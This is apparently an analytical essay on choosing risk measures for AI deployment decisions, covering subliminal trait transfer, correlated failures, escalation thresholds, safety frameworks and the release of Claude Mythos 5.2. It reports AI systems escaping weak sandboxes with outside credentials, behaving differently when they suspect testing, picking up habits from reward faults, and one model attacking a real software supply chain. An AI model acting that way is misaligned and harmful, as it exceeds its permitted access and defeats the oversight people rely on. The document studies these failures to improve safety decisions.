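One objection to the argument is that developers can be wrong about what is harmless. Cloud and colleagues (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) reported that a language model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. The traits included a liking for a particular animal and a tendency towards harmful behaviour, and the data included lists of numbers, code and written reasoning.

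van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with small open models and added politicians and actors:

- They told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal or person.
- The teacher continued lists of random numbers, and a filter removed any reply that contained anything else.
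- They trained a "student", which began as a copy of the same model, on 10,000 of these lists.
- They asked the student for its favourite and compared it with a student trained on lists from a teacher with no such instruction.

A Qwen2.5-7B student trained on lists from a teacher model that favoured Donald Trump named Trump in about 78% of replies, compared with 0.06% for the control. Such lists gave little sign of the teacher's preference. A simple classifier trained to distinguish the lists of a teacher that favoured pandas from the control's lists had an AUROC of 53%, barely better than guessing.

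The effect was weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves, and it almost disappeared in the model Ministral-8B. Some students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal. Transfer also seems to require closely related models. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a Qwen student trained on number lists from a cat-loving OLMo teacher named cats 1.2% of the time, down from 2.0% before training. But *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) mentions a related attack that does transfer between models. In this attack, someone deliberately poisons training data, and the attack still works after paraphrasing.

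Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect in open models is a by-product of LoRA, a training method that saves computation by adjusting a small add-on instead of the whole model. In their tests, transfer was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. One student named wolves in 97.9% of replies under the system prompt used in its training, but in 13% with no system prompt. A developer who tested the student without that prompt would probably have found nothing unusual.

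Later work has found the effect in more settings. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in all eight of its new training tasks and presents a method for finding and preventing it. Those experiments also used LoRA, so they don't contradict Nief and colleagues. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found that a trait can pass through scores alone, when a student trains on its own outputs and a judge model with the trait grades them. They detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model.

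The differences between the number lists were not harmless under the definition, because the developer could decide to train another model on the lists, and the loss from that decision depends on which lists the teacher wrote. So these experiments show that a developer can put behaviours in the wrong group, but not that variation within a correct group matters.

A developer who suspects such a mistake can include it in the expected loss. If there is a 1% chance that training on System A's replies would pass on a fault costing $500,000, this adds $5,000 to the expected loss of that training. The entropy of the replies would be a poor guide to this risk. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that transfer was generally stronger when the teacher was restricted to one-digit numbers than when it could use three digits, even though a one-digit number can have at most 3.3 bits of entropy and a three-digit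 number about 10. They had expected shorter numbers to weaken transfer because they leave less room for a hidden signal.

### Goblins and O-rings

Harmless surprises can also be evidence that a developer misunderstands its system. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Staff later found that 66.7% of the mentions came from users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5% of responses. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

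The cause was a fault in training. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward had applied only to answers with them. A dangerous habit might have spread in the same way if a reward had favoured it, so the weakness in OpenAI's training mattered more than the mentions of goblins.

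Richard Feynman made a similar point after the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986. On earlier flights that returned safely, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the shuttle's booster rockets. Because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test, officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that "Erosion was a clue that something was wrong," because the rings were not designed to erode.

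In both cases, harmless variation counts as evidence about something else, and the value of information can measure how much that evidence is worth. Suppose that, in the release decision with a 4% chance of a flaw, 30% of flawed systems and 3% of sound ones have some odd verbal habit. Finding the habit would raise the chance of a flaw to 29%, and the developer would hold back. Not finding it would lower the chance to 2.9%, and the developer would release. Checking for the habit is worth about $20,000. The developer's uncertainty about whether the system has the habit is about 0.25 bits. The developer would be just as uncertain about an equally common habit unrelated to flaws, but checking for that habit would be worth nothing.

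In these cases, behaviour matters when it differs from what the developer expected. System A's 1,024 wordings are no cause for concern if the developer designed it to vary its replies, but even a second polite wording would be a reason to investigate if it was designed to give one fixed reply. KL divergence between predicted and observed behaviour can detect such surprises, even among behaviours with the same loss. Someone still has to find out what caused them, though most probably have ordinary explanations.

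### Many replies and many copies

Variation that is harmless once may matter when it happens millions of times. OpenAI observes that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be charming, but the habit became hard to miss as it spread. The developer's decision covers all the replies, so it is a mistake to calculate the loss for only one. If the thousandth goblin annoys customers, the variation is not harmless, because two series of replies with different numbers of goblins have different losses and belong in different groups.

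Too little variation can also be dangerous. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies of System B once a day. The copies might fail independently, or they might share a fault that makes them all fail on the same day.

| | Copies fail independently | Copies all fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per day | $1 million | $1 million |
| CVaR at 99% | $4.4 million | $100 million |
| Entropy of all the copies' behaviour | 11.4 bits | 0.011 bits |

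The more dangerous group of copies has a thousandth of the entropy. A developer who tried to minimise entropy would choose it.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same model can fail at the same time on the same input, and that their agreement can then look like reliability. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses a model calculation to estimate the capital each agent needs to cover its recoverable financial losses at the 99% level. A single agent needs $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, each needs $153 because they rarely fail together, but if all 256 share one underlying model, each needs $782.

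Using models from different companies may not be enough to catch mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of this agreement may come from the questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models can agree more than chance predicts without depending on each other if both fail on hard questions and succeed on easy ones. Whatever the cause, shared errors make one model less useful for catching another's mistakes.

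More variation in wording does not solve the problem. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied groups of agents that wrote code, screened job applicants or reviewed scientific papers. As the agents exchanged comments, their scores converged. The coding groups produced fewer security flaws overall, but some flaws became more common. Rerunning the groups with different random draws changed their answers superficially but did not reduce these risks, and neither did combining different models.

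So it is variation in when the copies fail that protects the developer. This variation does not count as harmless, because it changes the distribution of the total loss. Variation in wording can at most be evidence about it. Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for such evidence in 38 models in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They measured how similar in form two models' answers were by how much better the texts compressed together than separately, after allowing for how often each character appeared. They then checked how often the same two models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated tests.

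Pairs of models whose answers differed more in form shared fewer mistakes, even after Tieman and Markou controlled for differences in meaning and ability. Agreement on wrong answers beyond chance fell by about half, from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different, where the maximum is 1. The average rank correlation was only −0.216, so a developer could use the method to choose which pairs to test together, but not to conclude that a pair will fail independently.

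### Users who want the same behaviour

Some users may value predictability for its own sake. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company brought the old model back as an option. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 of their posts. About 13% described practical dependence on GPT-4o, and some of these users had learned its quirks and built their work around its outputs. About 27% expressed emotional attachment. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found that trust and continuity of relationship were the largest category of reasons for keeping the model, at 22.55% of the total.

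These users' complaints show that a change in style can harm people, but they provide little evidence about entropy. The users objected to a switch from one model to another, and often to having no choice about it. A model that gave the same reply every time, then changed overnight to a different fixed reply, would have zero entropy before and after. KL divergence would detect the change, but not whether users disliked it. The posts Lai studied also came from only 381 accounts that had joined a protest, so they do not show how most users felt.

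Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, studied variation within one model by showing each of 19 people a single answer from GPT-4 and two sets of ten answers to the same question. They found no statistically significant differences in the questionnaire responses. In interviews, some participants took similar answers as a sign of reliability. One said that frequent disagreement among answers would reduce their trust, but also thought that the varied answers showed how much the system knew.

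Variation in wording can harm users even when no single wording is worse than another. Suppose that System A's users would be equally happy with any one wording but dislike the changes between them. A loss calculated reply by reply would miss this harm, because it comes from the variation itself. Of the objections, this comes closest to showing that harmless variation counts in itself, but the variation here is not harmless. Users would be happier if the developer released a version with one fixed wording, so the loss differs between releasing that version and releasing the current one.

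The developer can account for some users' annoyance at inconsistent wording by asking what they would pay for consistency, or how many would leave without it. Entropy would be the right measure only if their annoyance grew with the number of bits. Other users, such as people who want ideas for stories, would pay for more variety.

### Definitions that a developer can bend

A developer that wants to release its system has a reason to describe possible harms as mild. Feynman gives an example of this danger involving the space shuttle's main engines. The US aviation regulator counted a crack in a turbine blade as a failure, but those who argued that the engines were safe counted only a complete break, and by that definition no engine had failed. Entropy requires no severity ratings, so it may seem harder to manipulate than a consequence-weighted measure.

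A developer can also skew the probabilities. Feynman reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. With the engineers' estimate, the entropy of whether a flight ends in disaster is 0.081 bits, nearly 450 times the 0.00018 bits given by the managers' estimate. A developer that measures entropy from test results has less freedom, but still chooses the prompts, the temperature and the criterion for treating two answers as the same. Liu's looser criterion nearly doubled the share of questions on which all ten answers fell into one group.

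Entropy is also easy to lower without making a system safer. The developer of the system that combines A's wordings with B's deletions could restrict it to one polite wording. Its entropy would fall from 10.001 bits to 0.011 bits, but it would still delete records just as often.

This objection gives a reason to distrust severities set by a developer with a stake in the result. It does not show that harmless variation counts in itself or as evidence, or that the variation was actually harmful. An outside reviewer could set the severities before testing starts, or publish a range of them so that others can see whether the decision depends on which one is used. The reviewer would also need to define failure, since someone who counted only completely broken blades could assign a very high severity to engine failure and still report that no engine had failed.

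## Choosing a measure for a deployment decision

A measure that suits one decision can mislead a developer about another, so the developer should start from the decision:

1. Name the decision, the options and the person who will decide.
2. Group behaviours that have the same loss under every option.
3. Give each group a range of losses and a range of probabilities, wide enough to include the estimates of reasonable critics.
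4. Choose an average, a tail measure or a worst case.
5. Check whether the same option is best throughout the ranges. If it is, decide. If not, find the value at which the best option changes.
6. Report whatever remains unsettled, including that value.

The choice in step 4 depends mainly on scale, reversibility and adversaries. An average suits a system that runs so often that gains and losses even out. But if one bad period could ruin the developer or its customers, or if nobody could repair the harm, the developer also needs a tail measure. When attackers choose the inputs, the developer needs the worst case over the attacks it considers realistic.

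| Decision | Can the developer undo it? | Do attackers matter? | Measure to decide by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | Mostly, by withdrawing the system | Yes | Expected loss, with limits on the tail and on realistic attacks |
| Release of model weights | No | Yes, and they can alter the model | Worst case for a stated level of attacker effort |
| Replacing a version | Yes, if the old version is still available | Sometimes | Change in expected loss, with divergence as an early alarm |
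| Choosing the next test | Usually | Rarely | Value of information |
| Sending an answer to a human | Yes, until the customer acts on the answer | Rarely | Expected loss from that answer |

### General release

Suppose a company has built a customer-service agent that saves $2 of staff time per run. Letting the agent delete records would save another 50 cents. The company can release the agent with that permission, release it without, or hold it back.

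The agent made no wrongful deletions in 100,000 test runs, so the method of Kher and colleagues gives an estimated rate of about 1 in 100,000. Reviewers estimate that a wrongful deletion would cost between $200,000 and $2 million. The permission therefore adds between $2 and $20 of expected harm per run for a benefit of 50 cents, and the company should withhold it whichever reviewer is right. Even at the lowest cost estimate, it would take about 1.2 million runs without a wrongful deletion to show with 95% confidence that the permission was worth granting.

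The agent also pays a wrong refund in 1% of runs. Reviewers estimate that each one costs between $20 and $500, depending on how many customers they think would leave, so the expected harm is between 20 cents and $5 per run. Releasing the agent is worthwhile only if a wrong refund costs less than $200 on average. The estimates fall on both sides of $200, so the release decision is still open.

At a million runs a day, if mistakes were independent, the number of wrong refunds would be within 2% of 10,000 on most days. But a faulty update that made every refund wrong would cost 100 times as much as a normal day's mistakes, and customers who discovered a phrase that always produced a refund could push the error rate far above 1%. A daily limit on payouts would cap the loss in both cases.

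Large AI companies also restrict systems instead of only releasing or withholding them. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products use the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

### Releasing model weights

A developer can stop running a model on its own servers at any time, but it cannot recall published weights, the parameters that people need to run the model. In the earlier release decision, the developer gained $100,000 from a sound system and lost $1.9 million on a flawed one, with a 4% chance of a flaw. Suppose it could offer the system through its own servers and would withdraw a flawed one after a tenth of the damage, losing $190,000. The expected gain, in thousands of dollars, would be 0.96 × 100 − 0.04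 × 190, or 88.4. If publishing the weights gained $150,000 from a sound system because more people would use it, the expected gain would be 0.96 × 150 − 0.04 × 1,900, or 68. Publishing would be the better choice only if the chance of a flaw was below about 2.8%.

This calculation still averages the loss. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the company will not see what they do with it. A low rate of harm in the original model is weak evidence of safety if a few hundred dollars of retraining would raise it. The company should therefore test versions that an attacker with a stated budget could produce, and use the worst result as its measure.

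Holding a model back also carries risk, although the earlier calculation gave it a loss of zero. The non-profit evaluator METR points out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that thieves can steal an unreleased model's weights, staff can misuse it, and the model could pursue unintended goals inside the company. Withdrawing a public service stops customers from misusing the model, but thieves can still steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them. METR recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, calling for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run.

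### Replacing one version with another

When a developer replaces one version of a model with another, KL divergence is an easy way to detect a change in behaviour. The developer can run the new version on stored conversations and estimate the divergence from each reply's probability under both versions. People can then find out what changed by reading the replies whose probability rose by the largest factor.

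The new version can be more harmful even if the alarm does not go off. With a threshold of 0.1 bits, the alarm would go off if System A dropped half its wordings, a change of 1 bit, but not if deletions rose from one in a million to one in a thousand, a change of 0.0085 bits. The developer therefore has to count the harms on its list in both versions whether or not the alarm goes off, and run targeted tests for any that are too rare to count. The decision then depends on the change in expected loss, including losses from the old version's faults.

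OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* recommends deployment simulation for comparing model versions, because changes in users and tasks otherwise make the comparison harder to interpret. Mistakes in simulated tool responses can reveal to an agent that the setting is artificial.

A developer that compares each version only with the last one can miss a large total increase in expected harm. If each of ten successive versions raised expected harm by 20%, the tenth would have about six times the expected harm of the original. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi raises this concern about Anthropic, which describes a new model's alignment risk as changes from an earlier assessment. The blogger likes the format but fears that the company will dismiss each small change and keep relying on arguments that no longer hold. A developer can catch the total increase by also comparing every new version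 with a fixed early one.

### Choosing the next test

The refund company's decision to release its agent depends on whether a wrong refund costs more or less than $200 on average. Suppose the company thinks the average is equally likely to be $50 or $300. The expected harm is then $1.75 per run, and releasing the agent gains 25 cents. If the company first found out which figure was right, it would release the agent only at $50, for an average gain of 75 cents. Knowing the cost is therefore worth 50 cents per run, or $500,000 over a million runs. The company can investigate the cost by following up past refund mistakes, without running the agent. Once it has removed the agent's permission to delete records, a better estimate of the agent's tendency to delete them would not help with this decision.

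If the uncertainty is about the model's behaviour, the most useful kind of evidence depends on the specific question. According to OpenAI, fixed tests track known failures from one model to the next, while production data cover more varied situations but can miss rare failures. Safeguards that block an action also hide what the model would have done without them. For failures that are rare or too dangerous to wait for, OpenAI uses AI auditors that repeatedly alter a task to provoke misbehaviour. An auditor can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary use, because the auditor deliberately searches for failures.

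Before running any test, the developer should write down which results would change its decision. thezvi complains that Anthropic did not make this clear for Mythos 5.2. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its next biology threshold. thezvi agreed, but asked how high the estimate would have had to be to reach it.

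### Sending uncertain answers to a human

For each answer, a system can reply by itself or pass the question to a person. Let p be the chance that the system's answer is wrong, h the chance that the person's answer is wrong, L the loss from a wrong answer and c the cost of the person's time. Passing the question on is better when

(p − h) × L > c

Suppose it costs $4 to have a person answer a question, and the person is wrong 1% of the time. If a wrong answer about opening hours costs $5, the system should pass the question to the person only when its own answer is more than 81% likely to be wrong. If a wrong answer about a medicine's dose costs $10,000, the threshold is 1.04%. A developer that uses one entropy threshold for both kinds of question will waste staff time on questions about opening hours, let dangerous answers through, or both.

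Semantic entropy can still help estimate p. The developer would have people check a sample of answers at each level of entropy and record how many were wrong. Liu found that some wrong answers have zero entropy because the model gives them every time. If checks showed that 5% of zero-entropy answers about doses were wrong, a pharmacist should review all such answers. If the pharmacist had time for only some, the developer should rank questions by (p − h) × L rather than by entropy. This would put a question with a 3% chance of a wrong dose far ahead of one with a 30% chance of wrong opening hours.

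### Probability and severity in current frameworks

Companies and lawmakers describe severity more precisely than probability. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53, which requires frontier AI developers to publish such a framework. It covers "foreseeable and material" risks, including the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, but it doesn't attach a number to "foreseeable and material". A cut-off based on severity alone can also exclude the risk with the larger expected loss. With a cut-off of $1 billion, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $2 billion incident is included, with an expected loss of $2 million, while a 1 in 10 chance of a $900 million incident is excluded, even though its expected loss is $90 million.

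OpenAI says it estimates both the probability and the severity of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. It is still developing a method for harmful manipulation. It assigns models to risk tiers, which describe what a model can do rather than how likely harm is, and uses "holistic judgment" to make the final decision. The company treats a single capability test result as a lower bound, since users may find better ways to draw out a model's abilities. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. When it accepts a risk, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might fail, much like the last step of the procedure above.

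The EU code requires a safety margin but lets each company choose its width. In its older *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy very capable models until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the level of assurance needed is very unclear.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is closer to a decision-theoretic approach in one respect, because it aims for benefits to the world that outweigh the downsides. But it calls for a "strong argument" from developers instead of a number. One example is an argument that small groups of users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

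One threshold in the policy is numerical and applies if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is automating the research. For Mythos 5.2, thezvi cites an estimate of 1.88 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28 and 32 of 100 refits of the data giving 2 or more. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, but thezvi argues that nobody could rule out that it had.

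A developer can settle such a case by comparing losses. If the 32% is roughly the probability of a crossing, Anthropic should act as though one had happened whenever the loss from missing a real crossing would be more than about 2.1 times (0.68 / 0.32) the loss from taking unnecessary precautions. OpenAI counts a threshold as crossed when it can't rule this out, which implies a much higher ratio. The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

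### The case of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 with an overall rating of low for the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists the evidence Anthropic uses, including monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and study of the model's internal workings. But a decision-maker cannot calculate an expected loss from a rating of "low", which could mean 1 in 1,000 to one reader and 1 in 100,000 to another.

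The rating also combines the risk with Anthropic's uncertainty about it. For the previous version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from very low to low, citing increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

The sandbox test is more specific. Anthropic put the model in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine it. The model could complete most of the tasks only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The improvement is far too large to be due to chance. Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3% of scenarios, and its difference from Mythos 5.2 is well within sampling error if Anthropic tested both on a similar number of scenarios.

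The model should break out of its limits less often in use than the 3.1% measured in the test, because ordinary tasks seldom present this opportunity and real sandboxes should be stronger. If 1 task in 10,000 offered a similar opportunity and the model behaved as it did in the test, it would break out in about 3 tasks per million. If 1 in 100 did, the figure would be 310. The decision-maker also needs to know what the model did with the files, since reading a harmless file could count the same as using a stolen password to delete a database.

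The model's awareness of tests makes such results harder to interpret. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real settings. But a count of how often a model voices suspicion does not show whether the suspicion changed its behaviour. More broadly, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening in AISI's pre-release tests.

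A model's overall rate of misbehaviour in a test can differ greatly from its rate when it doesn't suspect it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of cases and suspects it is being tested in 90%. Its rate of misbehaviour in the other 10% could be anywhere from zero, if it misbehaved only when suspicious, to 30%, if it misbehaved only in those cases. A developer could show the actual figure by publishing the rates with and without suspicion for the same test.

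cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, asks for evidence of this kind. Anthropic's automated audits found that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour.

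It is hard to predict whether a model will behave better or worse when it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, although most people would expect a model to behave better when it thinks someone is watching. The tests still helped to rank the models, because those that did better in tests also tended to do better in production. Suspicion can also lead to real harm. During an AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people outside the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in replications, the model often reasoned without good grounds that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important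 evidence even when the model thinks the setting is simulated.

Together, the figures support the claim that, in tests, Mythos 5.2 breaks out of a weak sandbox much less often than its predecessors did. They don't show how often the model would cause harm in use. A company deciding whether to give the model access to a live database would do better to restrict that access, as in the refund example, than to rely on the rating or the test results.

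### Scoring a developer's forecasts

Chan proposes testing the developer's understanding as well as the model. In a prediction evaluation, a regulator builds new versions of tests the developer has already run, with more varied inputs. The developer reads a description of the new tests and, without running them, predicts whether the model will succeed at each task. The regulator then compares the predictions with the results. A developer that does little better than chance probably doesn't understand how its test results carry over to deployment. Under the EU code, the accuracy of past assessments is one factor in choosing a safety margin, and prediction evaluations would provide a record of that accuracy.

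Chan admits that a developer might learn more by running extra tests instead of making forecasts. If nobody can predict test results well, the forecasts would also fail to distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

Scoring forecasts is harder. Underestimating a dangerous ability usually does more harm than overestimating it, so a regulator may want to penalise underestimates more heavily. Suppose a developer is forecasting how many of 100 hacking tasks its model can solve, and thinks every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. If the penalty depends only on the size of the error, the best forecast is 50. If underestimates are penalised nine times as heavily per task, the best forecast is 90. A regulator that knows this can treat 90 as a figure that the developer thinks has only a 10% chance of being too low, but one that mistakes it for the developer's best guess will think the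 model far more capable than the developer does. If the penalty for underestimates is heavy enough, every developer will forecast 100 and the regulator will learn nothing from the forecasts.

Chan suggests grading the developer's reasoning as well as its forecasts, or penalising consistent overestimation over many evaluations. The regulator could also ask for probabilities and score them by log loss, which rewards honest reporting, as derived earlier. It can then give missed dangers more weight when it decides what to do. This separates what the developer believes from how bad each mistake would be. Scoring works only if the developer cares about its score, and a company that badly wants approval may accept a poor score in exchange for an early release.

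### Making understanding part of the decision

A developer could follow the whole procedure and still have a decision-maker who doesn't understand the result. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that haste and AI-written documents now allow a company to produce a convincing safety case that nobody there really understands. They propose that the decision-maker show an understanding of the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and the reasons for framing it that way.

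Two documents would record this. One explains why the understanding is sufficient, including whether the argument's simplifications are "true enough" for the decision. In the refund example, the assumption that mistakes are independent is true enough on a normal day but not after a faulty update. In the other, the decision-maker gives evidence that they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise, and states what they don't understand and whether it matters.

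Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Doing so led them to change the system and its safety argument as well as the paperwork. But they ran the trials themselves, and nobody has yet taken the tests they devised for decision-makers, so it is unknown whether the method would stop a bad release. They also found that frontier developers don't provide safety cases that customers could build on, so the company in the refund example has to gather most of its evidence itself.

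### Who sets the losses

A developer that sets its own loss values has a reason to set them low, and some of the harm falls on other people. If a contract limits System B's developer to paying $10,000 for each deletion, the developer's own expected loss is $10 per run, but the total expected loss, including customers' losses, is $1,000 per run. A measure for judging whether a release is acceptable has to use the total.

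Companies can also leave a harm out of their frameworks. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the *Preparedness Framework* counts a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. This would exclude a severe harm that nobody can yet measure, although it would be better to include the harm and give it a wide range of possible losses. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The EU's code lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, and the framework that OpenAI later wrote to comply with the code includes it.

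Competition adds to the pressure. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases high-risk AI without comparable safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not provide adequate protections. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, on the grounds that a pause by one careful company could let the least careful ones set the pace.

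The usual reply is that outsiders can challenge a published standard. One of the people who first developed these policies writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they were meant to work partly because falling short in public would be embarrassing. The dispute over Mythos 5.2 somewhat supports this reply. Anthropic had published a threshold of 2, so thezvi could use the estimates to argue that the company had misapplied it. Anthropic had not stated a figure for biology, so thezvi could only ask what it was. But the criticism came after the release, and embarrassment does little to restrain a company that expects to earn billions from a model.

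A decision would be easier to challenge if the developer published the estimated loss at which it would change. In the earlier example, releasing is best unless a flawed release would cost more than $2.4 million (0.96 × $100,000 / 0.04). The developer's own estimate was $1.9 million. If it had claimed $500,000 instead, the published figure would still be $2.4 million, and a customer who expected to lose $3 million could object without redoing the analysis. The developer could still distort the figure by exaggerating the gain or understating the chance of a flaw, and outsiders can check those only if they can see the test results.

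Anthropic itself concludes that third parties should probably decide which safety arguments are adequate, through regulation or, in the shorter term, through auditors and standards bodies. These third parties could set minimum loss values for deaths, leaked records and other common harms, and let companies add the harms specific to their products. A company could still argue that a harm was unlikely, but it could no longer make a release look acceptable by assigning the harm a loss near zero.
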